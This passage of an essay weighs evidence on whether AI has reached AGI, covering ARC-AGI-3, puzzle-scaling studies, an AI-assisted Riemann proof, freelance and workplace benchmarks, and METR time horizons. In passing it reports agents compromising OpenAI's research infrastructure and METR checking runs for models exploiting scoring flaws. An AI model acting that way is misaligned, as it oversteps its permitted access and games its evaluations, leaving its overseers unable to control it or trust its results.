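With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline came from the tests with about 500 people. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that an AI that solved a game would still need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize attributes the result to Astra turning each game into a compact set of rules. Astra invented a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. One line, for example, recorded a plan to extend one arm to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. Astra's notes described the game it was playing, whereas GPT-5.5 had mistaken a different game for Breakout.

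*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score ignores computation inside the model, so an AI could consider ten thousand sequences of moves before making one without lowering its score. Counting moves also leaves out expense. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they won. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model and a person can be equally efficient without having formed the same idea of how a game works. Most definitions of AGI ignore such differences in method, so this difference would matter only if it made a model fail where people succeed, and there is little sign of that on these games.

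The foundation declined to call Astra an AGI partly because it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its other reasons are that the test has a narrow format, the same move always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. Much of ordinary life is different. A manager deciding what a failing department should be doing has no fixed goal to discover, and the same instruction may work on one employee and not on another. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

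These reasons are good, but Astra's result weakens an argument Chollet and his colleagues made in January. They held that AI systems reason well only in fields that their training covers thoroughly and where a computer can check the answers, and that human reasoning has no such limit. They wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to revolutionary innovation were still "within the realm of science fiction". Astra adapted efficiently to games it had apparently never seen, though it has not shown revolutionary innovation.

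The word "apparently" is necessary because a company could train on large numbers of imitation games. The foundation tried to prevent this by publishing only 25 games and keeping 110 private, with largely different mechanics. It forbids companies to retain the private games it sends to their models, and it watches for suspicious changes in the gap between public and private scores. That last check would work better if the foundation were clear about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes it as harder than the set used for commercial models. A model trained on imitations might still do well on the private games without having general intelligence. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out for Astra, but models from three companies passed 97 percent within eleven weeks, which suggests that either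 all three companies trained on imitations or the ability is real.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning in another way, by making familiar puzzles larger until the models failed. Sceptics cited its results widely. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others were swapping two rows of counters, ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could add disks or passengers without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

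The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the failure. One model made long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a few moves in a river puzzle that needs only 11. The researchers thought that large river puzzles might be rare on the web, which would mean that the model's success with the Tower of Hanoi depended partly on memory.

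Critics soon found two faults in the experiment. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) correctly pointed out that some of the river puzzles were impossible. Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as an author, later described the paper as a joke that had got out of hand. But the puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the simulator marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

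Lawsen's other objection was that the models ran out of tokens. A tower of *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all within about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, the largest tower that fits has 12 disks and needs 4,095 moves. Failures on larger towers therefore show nothing about reasoning. But the collapse came at about ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve a tower of 15 disks. That program appears in many textbooks, however, so writing it is weak evidence against the charge that models rely on memory.

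Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages so that no single answer was too long. The Apple paper was therefore wrong about the river puzzles and at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

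Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues then showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that even the failure on the tower depended on how the model was used. They gave it the procedure, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers before making each move. The system solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The collapse came from compounding errors, and checking each step prevented it. This does not show that the model could have discovered the procedure. The Apple experiment remains good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure in one unchecked answer, but we can infer little from it about agents that see the result of each move, as Astra did in games that ran to hundreds of moves.

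### A harder test after each success

Each time AI systems have mastered an ARC-AGI test, the foundation has replaced it with a harder one. To anyone who thinks that AGI has arrived, it can seem that no score would ever be enough, because the foundation would always ask for something more.

Chollet stated the rule in advance, though. In December 2024, when o3 broke the first test, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, a test can show that a system lacks some ability, but passing it shows only that the system no longer lacks that particular ability. Testing for another ability therefore doesn't change the definition of AGI. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said when ARC-AGI-3 came out that any rapid improvement would be real progress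 towards AGI. The foundation kept to this in September, rather than moving the goalposts by deciding after the fact that the games were trivial.

Under the same rule, the speed of the successes matters. The first test lasted five years, the second about 16 months before a model passed 90 percent, and the third less than six months if one accepts the adapter score. If finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI is supposed to become impossible, it is quickly becoming harder, at least for short puzzles and games on a screen. A sceptic who cites the latest unsolved test should also mention how long the earlier ones lasted.

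Critics may have a stronger objection to the next test, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and that it will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. If ordinary people can do the tasks easily, the test will follow Chollet's rule. But if the tasks require a kind of invention that most people never manage, a model could fail them and still be as generally intelligent as the average person, so the foundation would be testing for more than AGI.

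## What systems do in mathematics, paid work and the physical world

A player who wins an ARC-AGI game finds out at once, but most work doesn't provide such immediate feedback. If Chollet and his colleagues are right that AI reasons well only where a computer can check the answers, systems should do best in mathematics, where software can verify every step. They should do worse in paid work, where a client has to accept the result, and worse still in the physical world, where every attempt takes time and mistakes can cause damage.

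### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

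According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method shows that an equation has few solutions by using a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution, as (*x* − 3)⁵ has a zero repeated five times at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Confirming that a zero is repeated takes calculus, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he had the idea of applying a series of transformations instead, and that Claude determined how many were needed. He also credits Claude with the crucial later steps, writing that it "far outpaced me near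 the finish line", and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

Outsiders can't divide the credit more exactly because Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz calling the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's contribution mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to, although it produced a different new result about the zeta function. But the model may also have improved between August and November, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

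Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no readable paper. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms or from something already proved. The result doesn't depend on how Claude found a step or on whether anybody understands it. Lean has had bugs, so people checking a proof also use versions of the kernel that different people wrote in different programming languages, which are unlikely to all have the same bug (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the procedure). Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after the release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checking programs the community used come with formal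 proofs that the programs cannot accept an incorrect argument.

Lean can check a proof, but it cannot detect whether the statement proved is the right one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's public library, mathlib, 20 months before anyone had a proof. Alpöge's theorem matches the library's definition exactly and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

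### Is mathematics a special case?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means much for AGI. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people spent years building. Medicine and business have no comparable library, and formal verification is difficult there. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which people expected to change the world but which did not generalise to much else.

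Judging by what Alpöge has disclosed, Marcus is right about the guidance. He adds that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the human mathematician. But human mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the ability to prove it unaided can't be a condition of human-level intelligence.

The argument from mathlib is weaker than it looks. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes an analysis that found the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of Alpöge's code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including much established theory that mathlib had never contained, so Claude had to write much of the library it needed. Some of the code was padding, since Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce, within five days, a version of only 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of check. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge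 was joking about a written version of 250,000 pages, a figure that Marcus cites as a sign of inelegance.

The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean better than it fits Claude, since Claude models also write software and draw floor plans.

Marcus's point about checking is harder to answer, because a checker can turn rare successes into reliable ones. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, and a perfect checker rejects every wrong answer. The chance of getting a confirmed right answer from *N* attempts is

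1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With a reliable checker, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3 percent chance of solving a problem within 5,000 attempts. Without a checker, it would still produce about five right answers, but there would be no way to pick them out. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100 isn't accurate enough, since it would pass about 50 bad answers along with the five good ones. Developers also need an accurate checker during reinforcement learning, because the training strengthens whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

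The usual reply to Marcus is that mathematics is only one of many fields in which a computer can check answers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* likewise suggests that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation involved in improving models. But it concedes that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

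The reply is right that checkable work is valuable, but checks vary in speed and reliability. A computer can measure exactly whether a new version of a program runs faster. Tests of its correctness are nearly as quick, but they can miss a bug. Engineers can check a new training method on a small model in hours, but the method may still fail on a large one, which takes far longer and costs far more to train. It may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth starting. AI research includes all these kinds of work, so success at proofs makes it likely that AI can speed up some of it, but is much weaker evidence about the rest.

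In October 2026, after OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards AGI or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. He complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, and concluded that nobody could tell how far the ability extended. More proofs will not settle that question, but results in fields without an automatic checker like Lean might.

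### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is useful here because no program can reliably grade the work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The index consists of 240 paid projects, worth $144,000 in total, that freelancers had completed in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work without further help. In one project, it must turn a scanned site plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. Human evaluators compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects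 on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

These are substantial jobs. A professional needs 11.5 hours for the median project, and the average is 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent about eight months later, twice the score of the next best model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

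Better harnesses account for part of the rise. By the summer, the evaluators had added a second agent that played the client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Even $150 is a quarter of the average price of a project, but a real client who used an AI agent would also have to inspect everything and replace whatever was not good enough.

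The inspection is hard to automate. The evaluators tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score, so well over half of the projects it accepted must have been unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software and look at the geometry, which is the kind of work agents are worst at.

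Scores on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about checking, that AI can improve only where a computer can verify the answer. If that were true, scores should have stayed near zero, because even the best automatic judges make mistakes in grading this work. A weaker version still fits the results, because software can check parts of these jobs, such as whether a file opens or a floor plan has the right dimensions, and skill at those parts may have raised the total. The index also leaves out work that depends on conversation with the client or teamwork, so a score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could do all remote work.

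Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked AI by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. AI had failed every task when their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from one unusual organisation, but its staff know what good work looks like there. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may save its author a day, or may take as long to fix as to write.

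### GDPval and one-off tasks

AI systems look much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and software developers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as answering an unhappy customer or finding inconsistent prices in a set of purchase orders. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert 47.6 percent of the time, while GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and about 85 percent for GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026.

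The same model, GPT-5.5, scored 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Its results on the two tests differ mostly because the tasks are different. GDPval tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are good at producing, and the instructions contain nearly everything the model needs. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require the agent to operate design or video software and deliver several files that fit together. Judging from only one of these results would give a badly mistaken idea of how near GPT-5.5 was to replacing office workers or freelancers.

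OpenAI points out that GDPval tests one-off tasks, in which the model gets a single request and gives a single answer. The model does not have to notice that a request is a bad idea, improve a draft after criticism or remember what the same customer wanted before. Dwarkesh Patel found language models least useful for these parts of the work on his podcast. An 85 percent score therefore means that a model can match a professional on most well-described assignments of this kind, but somebody still has to describe the assignment, which is the difficult part of many jobs.

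### Developers who were slower with AI

A model that can do a task well may not make a worker faster at it. The research organisation METR tested this with 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

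Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The result can't be due to developers saving AI for harder tasks, because assignment was random. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers were too optimistic about the tools, knew their own code much better than the models did, and lost time checking and correcting what the models wrote.

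The trial was small and studied people whom AI is least likely to help, and the models it used are now far out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, which was also compatible with no effect.

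METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. This reluctance is itself some evidence of a benefit, but the first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. By early 2026, METR could no longer measure the effect well by asking developers to work without AI, because too many refused.

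### Driving and household robots

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, LeCun replied to a post in which Elon Musk welcomed the world to the "Singularity". He objected that we supposedly have superintelligence but still lack "level-5 autonomous driving", even though companies have billions of hours of driving data and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

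On the engineers' standard scale, a level 5 car could drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could, but no company has one. A level 4 car also needs no driver, but it works only within limits set by its maker, such as a particular city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that its level 4 cars were providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo or with it, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, with a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare.

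LeCun's wording is therefore accurate but misleading about how well machines can drive. Within their limits, these cars appear to be safer than human drivers. But when a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stood still in the road. They could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. A new driver would have found the junctions unpleasant but would probably have got through them.

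Driverless taxis are also weak evidence that AI is becoming general. Waymo's system is very impressive, but it is narrow AI. Waymo built it for driving, with special sensors, detailed maps and years of practice on the road, and it can do nothing else.

One person replied to LeCun online that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is true, but it partly supports LeCun's point, because almost none of that training was in driving. The teenager spent those years walking, watching and handling things, and learned enough from this to pick up driving in 20 hours. LeCun wants machines that can transfer general experience of the world in the same way.

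A recent result with robots suggests that some of the ability models gain from general training may extend beyond text and proofs to handling objects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Its predecessor had scored 27.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the systems built specially to control robots, and according to Anthropic it improved even at tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do.

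But a simulator is a kind of checker. It detects whether the block is in the box, and it can run any number of times without anything breaking. A real kitchen has wet plates, drawers that stick and a child in the way. LeCun's remark about the eight-year-old holds until a robot can tidy a house it has never seen, and results from a simulated pair of arms don't come close to showing that.

### Slow adoption and missing economic effects

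Hong and colleagues write that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people. They attribute this to AI's ability being overstated by benchmarks, which often include only tasks that are easy to mark and sometimes resemble what developers trained the model on.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow adoption instead. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Developing products, retraining staff and reorganising all take time, and a better model speeds up only product development. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

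Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, installed in many American hospitals, that missed two thirds of cases in an independent test. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who had noticed the infection first. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Even where the stakes are low, many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

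Missing economic effects could therefore mean that AI can't do the work, or that it can but few organisations have arranged to use it. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index help to separate these explanations because evaluators give the work directly to the AI, so the results don't depend on adoption. In October 2025 the best agent failed 97.5 percent of the projects, which is enough to explain why AI had not taken over that kind of freelance work. Fable 5.2 still fails 58.7 percent, so lack of ability still accounts for much of the remaining gap.

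Slow adoption explains more where AI already does well, as on GDPval's written tasks, but it would be a poor explanation in freelance markets, where a client can replace a designer with an agent the same afternoon. If agents keep improving at these projects and freelancers' earnings hold up for another two years, the most likely reason will be that the index leaves out something clients pay for, such as work they can trust without checking. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Freelance work therefore seems to be reorganising rather than disappearing, although the study mostly concerns models weaker than the current ones.

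How much the missing effects count against AGI also depends on what kind of system people claim to have. A tool that requires a company to redesign its work may take decades to pay off, however capable it is. But a machine that could replace human workers as Gubrud imagined, learning a company's habits as a new employee does, would require much less redesign, so its effects should appear much sooner. Their absence is good evidence that businesses did not have such a machine in 2025. It is still weak evidence about Fable 5.2, which had been on sale for less than a month by early December 2026.

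## Measurements of AI doing software and AI research

AI companies have less reason than anyone to adopt AI slowly, and the argument about self-improvement depends on how much AI can do for them. METR tests models on tasks that resemble the companies' work, and the companies have released some of their own figures. In METR's tests, the best public models can do work that takes a skilled person more than three days. But in OpenAI's records, agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

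### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores make it hard to tell how much real work a model could take over. Using human time also puts very different tasks on one scale, from a ten-second question about a file to a day of debugging.

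METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model in a harness six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

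Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a reversed S, falling from near 100 percent to near zero, when plotted against the logarithm of *t*, so that each doubling of length is an equal step. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

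Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the horizon is shorter at higher success rates. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives (*t*/*h*)ᵇ = 1/4, so if *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one. METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had about this ratio, with roughly 16 hours at 50 percent and four at 80 percent. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

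A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about 50 percent of the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks a model reliably completes can therefore rely on it more than the 50 percent figure suggests.

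Some of the longer tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering that METR released in November 2024. One example is making code run faster on an AI chip. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that most experts can make progress on a problem within eight hours. With two hours each, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents gained much less from extra time, which a test with a single short deadline would not have shown.

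### The results of November 2026

As models improved, METR began to run out of difficult tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Lee (2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error running from 5 to 66 hours. When a model can do nearly every task in the test, success or failure on one of the few remaining tasks can change the estimate a lot.

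Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to improve a measurable result as much as possible, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

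The models were weaker on tasks that require judgment, though they are improving at these too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test requires knowing what is worth finding out, which no program can check. A system without this ability could carry out a research plan very well and still need a person to choose it.

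Critics also doubt the main measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin cites differences from real work that METR had listed: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

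The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the times of those who succeeded understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

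### If the trend continues

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time from a horizon of 27 hours to one of *T* hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(*T*/27)

The 50 percent horizon would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, after 2.6 more doublings. That would take 9.5 months, until early September 2027. It would reach a work year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, in autumn 2028. If the 80 percent horizon stays at a quarter of the 50 percent one, it will reach each length two doublings, or seven months, later. The 50 percent horizon's rise from one hour to 27 in about 20 months implies a slightly slower rate, a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would reach the two lengths in 11 and 26 months.

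Errors in the estimate of the current horizon hardly affect these dates. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, each date comes about four months later. The dates depend far more on the doubling time. If it lengthened to a year, a horizon of 2,000 hours would be more than six years away.

Several things could lengthen the doubling time. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the recent gain in programming, and Toby Ord's estimate of the electricity needed suggests that companies can't keep scaling it up at the same rate. Companies may also choose to slow down. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. But AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

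The trend could also fail because very long tasks differ in kind from shorter ones. Someone who spends a year on a project learns a great deal about it, and may find in month nine that a decision in month two was wrong. A model with fixed parameters has to rely on its notes. There may soon be no reliable way to check whether the trend continues, because METR would have to pay several people for a year each to find out how long one such task takes.

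A 2,000-hour horizon on these tasks would not show that AI could do every job. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter, AI is ten doublings behind. It would reach the same horizon three years later if it improves at the same rate, and later still if nobody can check the work well enough to train AI on it.

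But AI might not need such a long horizon to do a lot of research. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts, and people split most year-long projects into parts that take days. Somebody then has to choose the parts and notice when the plan is wrong, and models lacked that kind of judgment in METR's November tests.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI two deadlines. By September 2026 it was to have an AI that could help with research as an intern does, and by March 2028 a more capable one that could do the work of a researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

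The evidence for this was mostly about how much people used agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full day to the total.

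Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once. The claim about the intern therefore depends heavily on the words "under human direction". That condition is reasonable, since human interns need direction too, but an agent that meets it may still be far from able to do research alone.

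OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which followed in November, reported that agents working unaided completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for signs of trouble, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that they succeeded at 72 percent of technical questions and 29 percent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Building these environments is a step in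 improving the next model, so weakness there matters more than the average suggests.

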